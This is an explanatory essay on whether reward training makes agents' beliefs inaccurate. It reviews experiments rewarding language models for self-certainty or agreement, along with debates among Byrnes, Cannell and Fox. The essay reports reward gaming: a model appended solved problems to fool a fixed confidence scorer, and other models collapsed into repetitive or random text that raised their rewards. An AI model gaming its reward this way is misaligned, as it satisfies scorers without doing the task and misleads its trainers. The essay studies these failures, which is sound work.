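Suppose the robot arm can grab the easy part now for a reward of 0.3, but doing so jams the bin and prevents any further reward. Or it can clear the bin first, which brings no reward now but leads to a position worth 10. With γ = 0.99, the arm's current position is worth 9.9 if it makes the better choice. The table shows the reward prediction error for each action under three sets of estimates.

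| Value estimates | Error after grabbing | Error after clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| All too high by 50 | −10.1 | −0.5 |
| All equal to 100 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

Raising every estimate by k adds γk to each error and subtracts k, so each error falls by (1 − γ)k whichever action the arm took. Here that is 0.5, and clearing the bin still comes out 9.6 ahead. If every estimate equals a constant c, the error becomes

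r + γc − c = r − (1 − γ)c

where r is the reward the arm has just received. Nothing else in the formula varies from one action to another. An agent that adjusts its policy after every step using only that step's error will prefer whichever action brings the most reward immediately, exactly as it would if γ were 0. The arm grabs the easy part.

With γ = 0.99 and a constant estimate of c = 100, the error is r − 1, so every reward below 1 produces a negative error. The estimate is correct only for an agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step forever. The negative errors do less harm than the loss of information about future rewards, because subtracting 1 from the credit for every action acts as a constant baseline. This mainly makes single runs switch between actions more often.

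The end of a task is an exception. Programmers usually set the value of a finished task to zero, since no more reward can follow. A robot arm that values every other position at 100 then has an error of 1 − 100 = −99 when it finishes successfully. Moving its gripper aimlessly gives an error of only −1, so the arm would learn to avoid finishing.

An agent with a longer credit window adds up the actual rewards over n steps before it relies on an estimate. It can still learn plans that bring reward within those n steps, but if the estimate is constant, it learns nothing about what happens afterward.

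Reward training can push inflated estimates to the top of their scale, where they all become the same. If an accuracy penalty lets every estimate exceed the true success rate by 0.5, parts with success rates of 0.2 and 0.4 get estimates of 0.7 and 0.9, which are still in the right order, but parts with success rates of 0.6 and 0.8 both get 1. Without a penalty, every part gets 1. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker always keeps its estimates in order, but at τ = 5 it turns chances of 0.2 and 0.5 into 0.974 and 0.993, and a little noise would hide the difference.

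If an agent's forecasts of 0.9 come true 60 percent of the time, an observer can correct for the inflation by reading 0.9 as 0.6. This doesn't work for a constant estimate, so it helps to measure the two faults separately. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. A forecaster who predicts a 70 percent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 70 percent of days, has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

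### Language models rewarded for confidence

In the closest direct tests, researchers rewarded language models for being confident in their answers, hoping to improve the models without an answer key. A model's confidence is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and in these experiments the reward rises with that confidence whether or not the answer is right.

These experiments can test whether such a reward raises confidence, and whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones afterwards. They can't test the formula r − (1 − γ)c, for two reasons. Confidence in an answer is much narrower than a value estimate, since it concerns one question and no later rewards. The usual training methods also score each answer as a whole and have no critic.

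Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a measure called self-certainty in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's own, so it is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model puts more of the probability on a few. It measures how strongly the model favors particular next tokens, which isn't quite the same as a belief that the answer is correct.

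Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on 7,500 competition problems. The model wrote seven answers to each problem, and GRPO then made the answers with above-average self-certainty more likely and the others less likely. Accuracy rose from 54.4 to 61.2 percent on MATH500, a test of similar problems, and from 67.3 to 79.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the MATH500 score to 63.6 percent. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, either reward raised the MATH500 score from 63.6 to 75.0 percent.

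Rewarding confidence can improve accuracy if the model is already more confident when it is right. Random rewards made Qwen2.5-3B much worse in the same setting, so GRPO's tendency to strengthen whatever a model already does does not fully explain the gains from rewarding confidence. These gains came quickly, with the model scoring 61.8 percent on MATH500 and 81.1 percent on GSM8K after ten updates, slightly higher than at the end of training.

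The model became more confident in both its right and wrong answers. Its self-certainty still distinguished the two, and did so better than in the model trained on correct answers, so the estimates were inflated but still informative. Self-certainty also rose in the model trained on correct answers, so a rise in confidence doesn't by itself show that training rewarded confidence.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained several models on the same problems and followed them for longer. The table gives their MATH500 accuracy in percent when self-certainty was the reward. Before this experiment, the "Instruct" model had already received extra training in following instructions, and the "Math" model in mathematics.

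| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Four of the five models ended below where they started. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is hard to reconcile with that of Zhao and colleagues. Their main run lasted about 59 updates, and accuracy held near its peak even in a run twice as long. Both groups used the same prompt, the same number of problems per update and the same penalty for moving away from the original model. Some other setting, such as the learning rate, presumably explains the difference, which would mean the method is fragile.

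Results also varied with the measure of confidence. Zhang and colleagues rewarded low entropy, another way to reward a model for concentrating its probability on few tokens. When they measured entropy token by token, Qwen3-4B improved from 59.1 to 78.8 percent, but training broke down in Qwen2.5-3B before update 40.

A closer count shows what the early gain of Qwen2.5-3B consisted of. Before training, the model found the right answer to 291 of the test problems, but 31 of these were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 updates it found 289, all but one in the right format. It had learned to present its answers without getting better at finding them. After 40 updates it found only 261. (Zhang and colleagues give this number as 235 in their text, but their own breakdown adds up to 261, which also matches the accuracy they report.)

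Zhang and colleagues think the models went from too little confidence to too much. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often come before a model reconsiders a step, became less common. In Qwen3-1.7B, their share of all words fell from 5.4 to 3.4 percent over 80 updates of self-certainty training.

In one of their examples, from training on low entropy, the problem is to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The original Qwen3-1.7B found the answer, −13x + 3, and then questioned it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates it gave the answer directly. After 80 it used a quicker method, added the coefficients of x incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking. The decline may come from this loss of checking, though word counts can't establish that.

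The specialized mathematics model kept improving, but Zhang and colleagues stopped at 80 updates, so it may not be an exception. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a similar model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, collapsed under a self-certainty reward after roughly 200 updates. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also questions whether rewarding average self-certainty brings lasting gains. Its method instead compares answers with one another to turn confidence into a yes-or-no reward, which it applies selectively.

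### Changing the answer or changing the belief

GRPO rewards answers that the model happens to be confident about. A more direct method adjusts the model's parameters in whatever way raises self-certainty, as one would to reduce a prediction error. This is closer to Byrnes's condition, in which training changes the world model to raise a reward that depends on it. When Zhao and colleagues tried the direct method, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. The self-certainty reward was the same as with GRPO, so how training used it made a large difference.

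Another of their experiments shows a different failure. The original model, kept fixed, scored the confidence of each answer. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. The scorer gave this extra text very high confidence, so the reward went up. Answers became much longer and accuracy fell sharply.

The scorer's beliefs never changed in this experiment. The other model found text that got a high score, which makes the result closer to sensor tampering than to wishful thinking. The same is true of many entropy rewards. In one run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, after a few updates the model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the question. Repetition is easy to predict, so the model's confidence in its next token may have been justified, but this was not confidence in an answer, because the model no longer gave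 one.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found several such shortcuts. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers very short, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy made answers repetitive. Rewarding self-certainty or agreement between answers failed more slowly. The researchers also varied four training settings, and nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after around 1,000 updates.

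### Language models rewarded for agreement

Agreement matches a belief about the answer better, because it ignores the answer's wording. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each question and was rewarded for every answer that matched the most common one. On three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on, its accuracy peaked at about double that of the original model. Early in training, it improved as fast as a model trained on correct answers.

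On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 training problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by a final answer that was almost the same for every question. On an easier set, accuracy collapsed after more than two passes through the problems.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a constant estimate. If we treat the share of matching answers as the model's implied confidence, that confidence was close to 1 for every question and no longer indicated which answers were right. The reward was also the same for nearly every answer, so the model could learn nothing more from it. A model trained on correct answers kept improving over the same period.

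The drift toward whichever answer a model already favours explains only part of this. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the drift continues until that answer has a probability of 1, and He and colleagues prove a similar result assuming the majority answer never changes. Suppose a model answers one question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. After training, it would always be right on the first and always wrong on the second. Its average accuracy would still be 0.5, and an observer could no longer use its confidence to tell the two questions apart. But it would not give both questions the same answer unless the majority answers changed. This can happen because one set of parameters produces all the answers, and finding an answer that fits every question is an easier way to get agreement than solving each problem.

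He et al. found evidence for both parts of this explanation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of its initial verdict, right or wrong. On the other three, its verdict changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. They also trained the model on larger sets of problems with an agreement reward. It did not collapse within 600 updates on sets of 32 or 128 problems, but it did on sets of 512 or more. They attribute this difference to small sets letting the model adjust to each problem separately, without changing its general behaviour much.

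They then chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 updates, the most common answer was wrong on all 32, and the model's answers to each problem had become more consistent. Reward had clearly strengthened false beliefs, yet the model did better on two tests with other problems. Better formatting may explain some of that improvement, since learning to finish an answer properly helps whichever answer the model gives. Whatever the cause, the higher test scores do not show that the beliefs the model was trained on became more accurate.

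Some models collapse much sooner than others. He et al. counted how many updates each model went through before fewer than 1 percent of its rewards matched those it would have earned for correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 updates. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. A likely reason is that their confidence was a better guide to the truth from the start.

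The damage after a collapse also varies. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge after they had collapsed in mathematics. Models trained on agreement did about as well on these tasks as before. In mathematics, their reasoning was still fairly orderly, but they put a wrong, consistent answer in the final box. Shafayat and colleagues saw random text under the same kind of reward, so collapse under that reward can take more than one form. Training on certainty or entropy affected other tasks differently because it had concentrated the model's probability on a small set of tokens.

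### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by recording the original model's majority answers once and using them as a fixed answer key. Many of these answers were presumably wrong, but the model could no longer increase its reward by making its answers agree on something else. Accuracy stayed stable and was about as high as with updated answers.

This seems to contradict the finding that a fixed scorer leads to collapse while an updated one does not, but the cases differ in how the model can raise its score. A recorded answer rewards only one response to each question, whereas a scorer that reads the whole text can also give high marks to text that no one expected when choosing the scorer, such as an extra solved problem. Keeping the source of the reward fixed therefore helps only if the model can't exploit it in another way.

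Two other remedies worked, at least for a while. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training close to the peak by checking accuracy on a labelled 1 percent of the problems. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on correct answers to all of them. In one version, they chose the easiest problems by how often the model had been right, and in another by how strongly its answers agreed with each other. The second method requires no answer key.

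Briefly rewarding a model for confidence may even help prepare it for training on correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through the problems with self-certainty as the reward, then for a second pass with correct answers rewarded, and the model scored 67.2 percent on MATH500. It scored 64.4 percent when correct answers were rewarded in both passes, and 63.2 percent when the two rewards were added together from the start.

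A reward that depends on the model's own judgement doesn't always lead to collapse. A study by He and colleagues trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution, then judged whether it was correct in response to a separate prompt, and that verdict was its reward. Around update 200 its verdicts became less accurate, apparently because it had found wrong solutions that it accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, which may have kept the verdicts accurate enough for the model to keep improving. Without earlier training in following instructions, the smaller model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

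According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without an answer key works. The experiments support the prediction that a reward for confidence can raise confidence without making answers more accurate. They less consistently support the prediction that this reward makes confidence less informative about which answers are right, since self-certainty sometimes remained a good guide.

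### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model to state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with each answer. With x = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

x − (q − x)²

This is the accuracy penalty described earlier, with no bonus for hope. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating confidence p, which earns p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² grows with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its chances honestly.

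Some penalties for inaccurate confidence encourage a model to state its confidence accurately but can also encourage it to give wrong answers. This would happen if the second term of the reward were a logarithmic score, which is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Stating the correct confidence would still be best for any given answer. But an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model would do better to be wrong on purpose unless it had an answer with at least about a 65 percent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty avoids this problem.

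They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions were missing one of these paragraphs, and another third were missing both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other sets of questions. The table compares the original model with one trained only to give correct answers and one trained with the penalty as well.

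| Measure | Original | Correctness only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, other questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Training on correctness alone lowered the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was always high. A model that claimed to be 100 percent sure of every answer and was right 63 percent of the time would have a calibration error of exactly 0.37. On the other questions, where the model was right 53.9 percent of the time, claiming 100 percent confidence would give an error of 0.46, which also matches. Since the AUROC was 0.50 in both cases, the model's stated confidence must have been close to constant.

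This is the predicted loss of information, but without the proposed cause. The correctness reward did not depend on stated confidence, and Damani and colleagues asked this model for its confidence only after training. The original model was already overconfident. If a model expresses certainty about everything, that is therefore weak evidence that reward has favoured its hopeful beliefs.

The model still contained some information about which of its answers were correct. Damani and colleagues also measured the probability that it gave to the tokens of its final answer. This had a calibration error of 0.36, nearly as bad as that of its stated confidence, but an AUROC of 0.72. Both estimates were inflated, but only the stated confidence was nearly useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A separate classifier trained on the model's answers reached an AUROC of 0.66 with a calibration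 error of 0.07. An agent that learned only from its stated estimate would have no access to the information in the other two.

With the penalty, the model lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on the questions it trained on and became far better calibrated. In mathematics, its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 after training on correctness alone. These results confirm that outside reward can train accurate estimates when inaccuracy is penalized. They don't show how large the penalty must be to offset a reward for hope, because this model received no such reward. Researchers could measure this by adding a bonus for stated confidence and increasing it until the estimates no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

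## When reward does train accurate beliefs

Damani and colleagues trained a language model to give accurate confidence estimates by penalizing inaccurate ones. An agent that acts on its beliefs may not need a separate penalty, because false beliefs lead to bad actions, which earn less reward. If this pressure is strong enough, reward training will correct the agent's beliefs, and the prediction of wishful thinking will fail.

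### Acting on a belief about a hidden state

The commenter Fox makes the theoretical case in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. An agent often can't see everything that matters for its next action. It then does best to act on its belief state, which is the probability of each possible situation, calculated with Bayes' rule from everything it has observed and done so far.

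Suppose half of the parts in the robot arm's bin are dry and half are oily. A quick lift earns a reward of 1 with a dry part and 0 with an oily one, while a slow lift earns 0.6 with either. On the arm's camera, 80 percent of dry parts look dull and 80 percent of oily parts look shiny. A dull part is therefore dry with probability 0.8, and a shiny part with probability 0.2. The quick lift is better when this probability is above 0.6, so the arm should lift dull parts quickly and shiny ones slowly.

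| What the arm believes | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Every part is dry | 0.5 |
| Every part is oily | 0.6 |
| The Bayesian belief after one look | 0.7 |
| The truth about each part | 0.8 |

The belief state also means the arm doesn't need to store each observation. If it looks at the part twice, with independent errors, and sees it once as dull and once as shiny, its belief returns to 0.5 in either order, and the arm lifts slowly. Acting on this belief earns 0.716 on average, compared with 0.70 for acting on the latest look alone. The gain is small, but no other way of using the two looks earns more on average.

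Fox thinks Alexander's story about Lion Country makes the wrong comparison. A day with a lion is worse than a day without one, but once the lion is there, running away is better than not running. The arm could make the same mistake if it favored seeing parts as dull because it earns 0.8 on average after seeing a dull part and only 0.6 after seeing a shiny one. When a part really looks shiny, seeing it as dull leads to a quick lift and an average of 0.2, while seeing it correctly earns 0.6.

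The policy gradient makes the right comparison. Let θ be the probability that the arm sees a shiny part as dull. The average change in the log-odds of θ is

αθ(1 − θ)(0.2 − 0.6)

This is the formula for the hopeful arm, with −0.4 in place of the bonus λ. Reward now pushes toward accuracy, and a bonus for seeing parts as dull would have to exceed 0.4 to reverse this. But the correction is slow. With α = 0.1, an arm that starts by misreading half of the shiny parts needs about 2,700 shiny parts to reduce that share to 1 percent.

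Fox compares this to an organisation that can't easily tell the people who report bad news from the people who cause it. Fox argues that until the organisation has enough data to separate them, it is right to discourage messengers to the extent that they might be culprits. A visual system that reports a lion is such a messenger. For the arm, the occasional misreading supplies the data, because it shows what happens when bad news isn't reported.

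Alexander agreed that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would send information about a possible lion to every part of its brain at once. He took his own careful glance around the brownies as a sign that his brain doesn't work this way. Fox had already limited the argument to agents whose beliefs are at least roughly Bayesian, and accepted that other agents have the problem Alexander describes.

A more serious limit is that many different beliefs can lead to the same best action, as with the earlier arm that attempts a lift whenever its estimate passes 0.5. An arm that is 99 percent sure a dull part is dry and 59 percent sure a shiny part is dry also earns 0.7, although the correct figures are 80 and 20 percent.

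Reward can favour a false belief over a true one if another part of the agent is flawed. Suppose the arm lifts quickly whenever it thinks a part is more likely dry than not. Some parts have a 0.55 probability of being dry. If the arm believes this, it lifts them quickly and earns 0.55, but if it believes 0.45, it lifts them slowly and earns 0.6. Reward training would therefore make the arm underestimate the probability that these parts are dry, to compensate for its bad rule. Fox's argument works best for an agent that already chooses well given what it believes.

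### Learning to see from a score

Jacob Cannell was the commenter who raised the Atari program under *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, according to a later post by Byrnes, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. Cannell's argument starts with AlexNet, a program that learned to classify labelled photographs. Each error changed every layer of the network, including the first, which came to detect edges and stripes much as the first stage of the visual cortex does. DeepMind used the same design for Atari games but replaced the labels with a signal derived from the score, and nobody had to tell the program what a ball or a paddle looked like.

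This example is less direct than it seems, because DeepMind's original Atari program used Q-learning. The score trained the program's vision through errors in its value estimates, so a lower score than predicted reduced the earlier estimate. This is predictive training, even though the program predicts reward.

Agents that train a policy as well as a value function can also learn to detect what is in their environment. *Understanding RL Vision* examined one that played CoinRun, a video game, and found features inside its network that detect objects in the game. Some of these features raised the agent's value estimate and others lowered it. The agent had therefore learned to recognise signs of failure, which a traveller in Lion Country supposedly learns not to do. Policy training and value training may both have contributed to this ability.

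Such agents can learn to see narrowly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, by Delfosse and Blüml (2025), agents failed at simplified versions of games they had learned. Some couldn't cross a road after the researchers removed the cars, or catch the ball in Pong when the opponent's paddle was easier to beat. The agents may have relied on cues that correlated with success in the original game, such as the opponent's movements. Because those cues were enough to score well, reward would have given the agents no incentive to learn anything more general.

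People also learn to notice new cues. Another commenter under Byrnes's post quoted an account of Beth Crandall's interviews with nurses who care for premature babies. The nurses could detect a dangerous infection before the hospital's tests could, but at first they could only call this intuition. By asking about particular cases, Crandall collected a list of cues, almost half of which were missing from the medical literature. Some were the opposite of the signs in adults. An infected adult becomes more irritable, but an infected premature baby who usually cries when lifted may stop crying. Tests often confirmed a nurse's suspicion the next day. The interviews show that people can learn to notice bad news when the outcome follows quickly, but they don't show whether the nurses learned from reward or from correcting their predictions.

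### One life or many

Byrnes replied to Cannell that the Atari score is an external reward, and that an Atari program can learn from a fatal mistake. If the program has a delusion about the ground ahead, its character falls into a snake pit, and the program starts again with a network less prone to the delusion. An animal that fell into the pit would die and learn nothing more.

Suppose an agent meets one pit in each game and at first sees it as solid ground half the time. Falling in gives a reward of −1, and avoiding the pit gives 0. With α = 0.1, the policy gradient needs about 1,080 games to reduce the chance of misperceiving the pit to 1 percent, and the character dies about 56 times in those games. An animal with the same learning rule has a 50 percent chance of dying at its first pit. If it survives, its reward was 0, so it has learned nothing and the next pit is just as dangerous.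 Only about one animal in a thousand would survive ten pits.

Programmers also rely on repeated lives. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that designers commonly choose an Atari agent's settings by testing each option for 200 million frames, then report results over the same number of frames. At the console's usual speed, each test lasts about 39 days of continuous play. An agent that has to learn within a single life can't compare learning rates this way.

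Cannell answered that most games give points throughout play, but he conceded that the Atari program, unlike an animal, learns across lives as well as within them. Evolution partly makes up the difference, as it does when animals fail to see lions. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution and markets as sources of ground truth for the learning inside them. But evolution corrects only errors that have affected survival for many generations, so it can't have adapted anyone's eyesight to school reports or tax letters.

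### Rewards from inside the agent

Cannell's case for rewards generated inside the brain depends on those rewards approximating the right signal. He thinks they might even work better than an outside score, because they can arrive more often. But a good approximation is harder to achieve than it sounds, because training exploits its errors. A signal that is right 95 percent of the time at first may be right much less often once training favors the cases in the other 5 percent.

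One way to meet the condition is to compute the reward in a part of the agent that reward training can't change. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the part of the brain that produces reward signals has a separate and mostly innate visual system, the superior colliculus. Byrnes suggests that it uses crude rules. Human infants may detect a face as three dark blobs in a triangle, and mice may detect a bird of prey as a dark blob that expands overhead. A person can't increase the reward from such a detector by learning to misread the world. They can look for things that trigger it, but this may give them an odd preference rather than a false belief. Byrnes compares this to the taste for ice cream, which appeals to rules that evolved for healthier food.

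This doesn't help with the school report, which only the learned parts of the brain can read. A reward that depends on their reading can still favour accuracy if mistakes are corrected often enough. Suppose a pupil gets a reward of 1 for reading the grade as an A+, whatever it really is. With probability c, a parent checks the report and corrects any misreading, which adds a reward of −3. Misreading a lower grade as an A+ then brings an average reward of 1 − 3c, while reading it correctly brings 0. Reward training therefore favours accuracy when c is above one third, provided the correction arrives within the credit window. Cannell's argument is sound for beliefs that others regularly check, but not for a report that only the pupil reads.

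Cannell's candidate for the brain's main internal reward is the value of information. This reward is zero for pure noise and for things the agent can already predict, and highest for patterns the agent can learn. Such a reward would discourage the delusion in Byrnes's original example, because someone who saw the same ocean everywhere would soon have nothing left to learn. But it would have to measure predictions against raw sensory input. If it used the agent's interpretation of that input, a false interpretation could make predictions look better.

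Byrnes accepts that curiosity is part of the human reward but doubts that it is nearly all of it. When his family moved house, his wife rehung many of their old paintings, even though they had a pile of others that had never been on a wall and would have offered more information. Cannell thinks people hang art largely for others. If Byrnes is right, some of the reward comes from what a person sees or believes, regardless of what they learn from it, and that part can act as λ.

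The two disagree less about the brain than the exchange suggests. In another discussion, Cannell writes that they both think the sensory cortex learns by prediction. He objects to the claim that reward could not train it.

### Beliefs from predicting reward

The most detailed evidence that learning about reward can produce accurate beliefs comes from Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023). *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports simulations of tasks that other researchers had given to mice. In the first task, a mouse smelled an odour and always got a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In the second, the liquid failed to come 10 percent of the time, so the mouse couldn't tell whether it was waiting for liquid or for the next odour.

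In the second task, the mouse's belief that a drink is coming should weaken as it waits. The probability is 0.9 just after the odour, about 0.82 (0.45/0.55) once half of all drinks would have arrived, and about 0.31 once 95 percent would have. A late drink should therefore be a surprise. In the first task, a drink becomes more certain the longer the mouse waits, so a late one should surprise it less. The activity of the mice's dopamine neurons, which resembles a reward prediction error, followed this pattern. It fell with later drinks in the first task and rose with later drinks in the second.

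Hennig and colleagues compared two models. The first was given the structure of the task and used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each of 25 states, which divided the waiting periods into steps of a fifth of a second. It then learned a value for each state. The second was a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activity back into itself and so can retain information about earlier inputs. At each step, this network received only an odour, a reward or nothing, without the states or their probabilities, and it learned to estimate value from its reward prediction errors.

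For each task, Hennig and colleagues trained twelve networks with 50 units each. After training, the networks' prediction errors were almost identical to the Bayesian model's, and their internal activity contained much of the same information. The researchers tested for this information by trying to reconstruct the 25 probabilities from a weighted sum of the units' activity.

| Variance in the Bayesian beliefs explained | Before training | After training |
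|---|---|---|
| Drink always comes | 38% | 61% |
| Drink sometimes fails to come | 41% | 67% |

The networks had learned to produce only one number, the value estimate, so the training target didn't require them to represent 25 probabilities. They gave similar results on a third task, in which the size of the drink changed every five trials without warning.

The figures before training can be explained by how a random network responds to the odour. Although it has learned nothing, its response lasts for a while, and a researcher can often combine the activity into a good estimate of the elapsed time. Hennig and colleagues got nearly accurate values from a suitable random network by training only the final weighted sum. The trained and random networks differed in how their activity changed over time. In the second task, a correct belief returns to its resting state about 15 steps after an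 odour if no drink comes. The trained networks did roughly this, but the best random ones took around 200 steps.

Networks with only two units also estimated value accurately, though their activity resembled the Bayesian beliefs much less. An agent can therefore predict reward accurately without representing everything in a full belief. Hennig and colleagues suggest that full beliefs might be more useful to an animal with different goals in the same place, such as finding water when thirsty and food when hungry.

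These networks learned through predictive training, in which they predicted reward. Their learning rule adjusts each connection in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by that connection's effect on the value estimate. If the drink didn't come, the error was negative and the estimate went down. A network that expected a drink after every odour would have overestimated the value late in the wait, and the missing drinks would have corrected it. The networks also took no actions, so a false belief couldn't lead them to a worse choice. Their success therefore supports predicting reward as a way to learn about the world, but it doesn't test Fox's argument that rewarding good actions will improve the beliefs behind them.

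### Conditions that favour accuracy

Reward training is most likely to produce accurate beliefs when five conditions hold:

1. The reward comes from outside, or any bonus for a false belief is smaller than the loss from the mistakes it causes.
2. The credit window is long enough to include those mistakes.
3. The agent meets the same kind of situation many times and sometimes varies its belief, so that training can compare the results.
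4. The agent survives its mistakes or can start again after them.
5. Its actions depend finely on the belief, so that even a small error sometimes leads to a worse choice.

The last condition can make up for a small failure of the first. As before, an arm with varied alternatives to the lift loses ½(v − p)² on average when its estimate v differs from the true chance p. Suppose a hopeful estimate earns a bonus of λv once, but the arm then uses the estimate for n such choices within the credit window. The estimate that brings the most reward is

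v = p + λ/n

With p = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.3 if the arm uses the estimate once and 0.21 if it does so ten times. Beliefs that guide many varied decisions should therefore be more accurate than beliefs that people enjoy but rarely use.

The table gives a rough judgement of how some familiar cases meet the conditions.

| Case | Outside reward | Consequences in time | Many trials | Survivable mistakes | Fine dependence |
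|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Nurse looking for infection | Mostly | Often by the next day | Yes | For the nurse | Partly |
| Lion | Partly | Yes | No | Often not | No |
| Tax letter | Partly | Often not | Few | Yes | No |
| Bitcoin arrow | No | None | Yes | Yes | No |

Plenty of trials and survivable mistakes don't help the Bitcoin investor, because a misread arrow has no consequences to learn from.

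## Separate predictive learning and the ways desire still reaches belief

The Bitcoin investor sees red arrows as red even though misreading them would have no consequences. This makes sense if the investor's visual system learns by predicting the next input from the eyes. A red arrow then corrects an expectation of green, however pleasant green would be. The usual remedy for wishful thinking is to train all of an agent's beliefs this way, on prediction errors, and to use reward to train only its choices.

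Byrnes thinks the brain works roughly this way. His evidence is that people don't keep opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding cash. Wanting cash may make someone open the wallet, but seeing that it's empty then changes their world model whether they like it or not. With a learning rate of 0.1, an expectation of 0.9 would fall to about 0.31 after ten openings and 0.11 after twenty. If reward trained the expectation instead, and hope brought a bonus that later disappointment didn't cancel, the same twenty openings would raise it on average.

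### Why observations can correct a belief

Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains why prediction is easier to learn than action. Suppose the robot arm predicts that its grip will hold with probability 0.8, and the part slips. A lower prediction would have been closer to the truth, and the arm can work this out without trying any other prediction. Now suppose the arm grips a part from above and gets a reward of 0.3. Gripping it from the side might have earned 0.1 or 0.9, so the reward doesn't show whether the arm should grip from above more often or less. If the arm made several movements before the reward came, it also can't tell which of them led to the reward.

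The policy gradient avoids this problem by averaging over many attempts, but Demski notes that its updates are very noisy and that the agent has to keep returning to the same situations. In actor-critic methods, the actor depends on the estimates of a critic that learns from observations. If reward also trained those estimates, they would no longer guide the actor reliably.

Demski's warning about this comes from the learning classifier systems that John Holland began to investigate in the 1970s. These programs consisted of many small rules that paid each other in virtual money. Under an early scheme called the bucket brigade, a rule that produced a good result received money and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it, which did the same in turn. For example, one rule might locate a part and activate another that lifts it. If a successful lift earns 8 and each rule passes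 back half of what it receives, the locating rule gets 4. But if a useless third rule responds to the locating rule and activates the lifting rule itself, it receives 4, passes 2 back and keeps 2.

Assigning credit to single rules was so hard that some researchers instead evolved whole sets of rules, which succeeded or failed together. If beliefs competed for reward in a similar way, a belief could gain strength just by being active shortly before something good happened.

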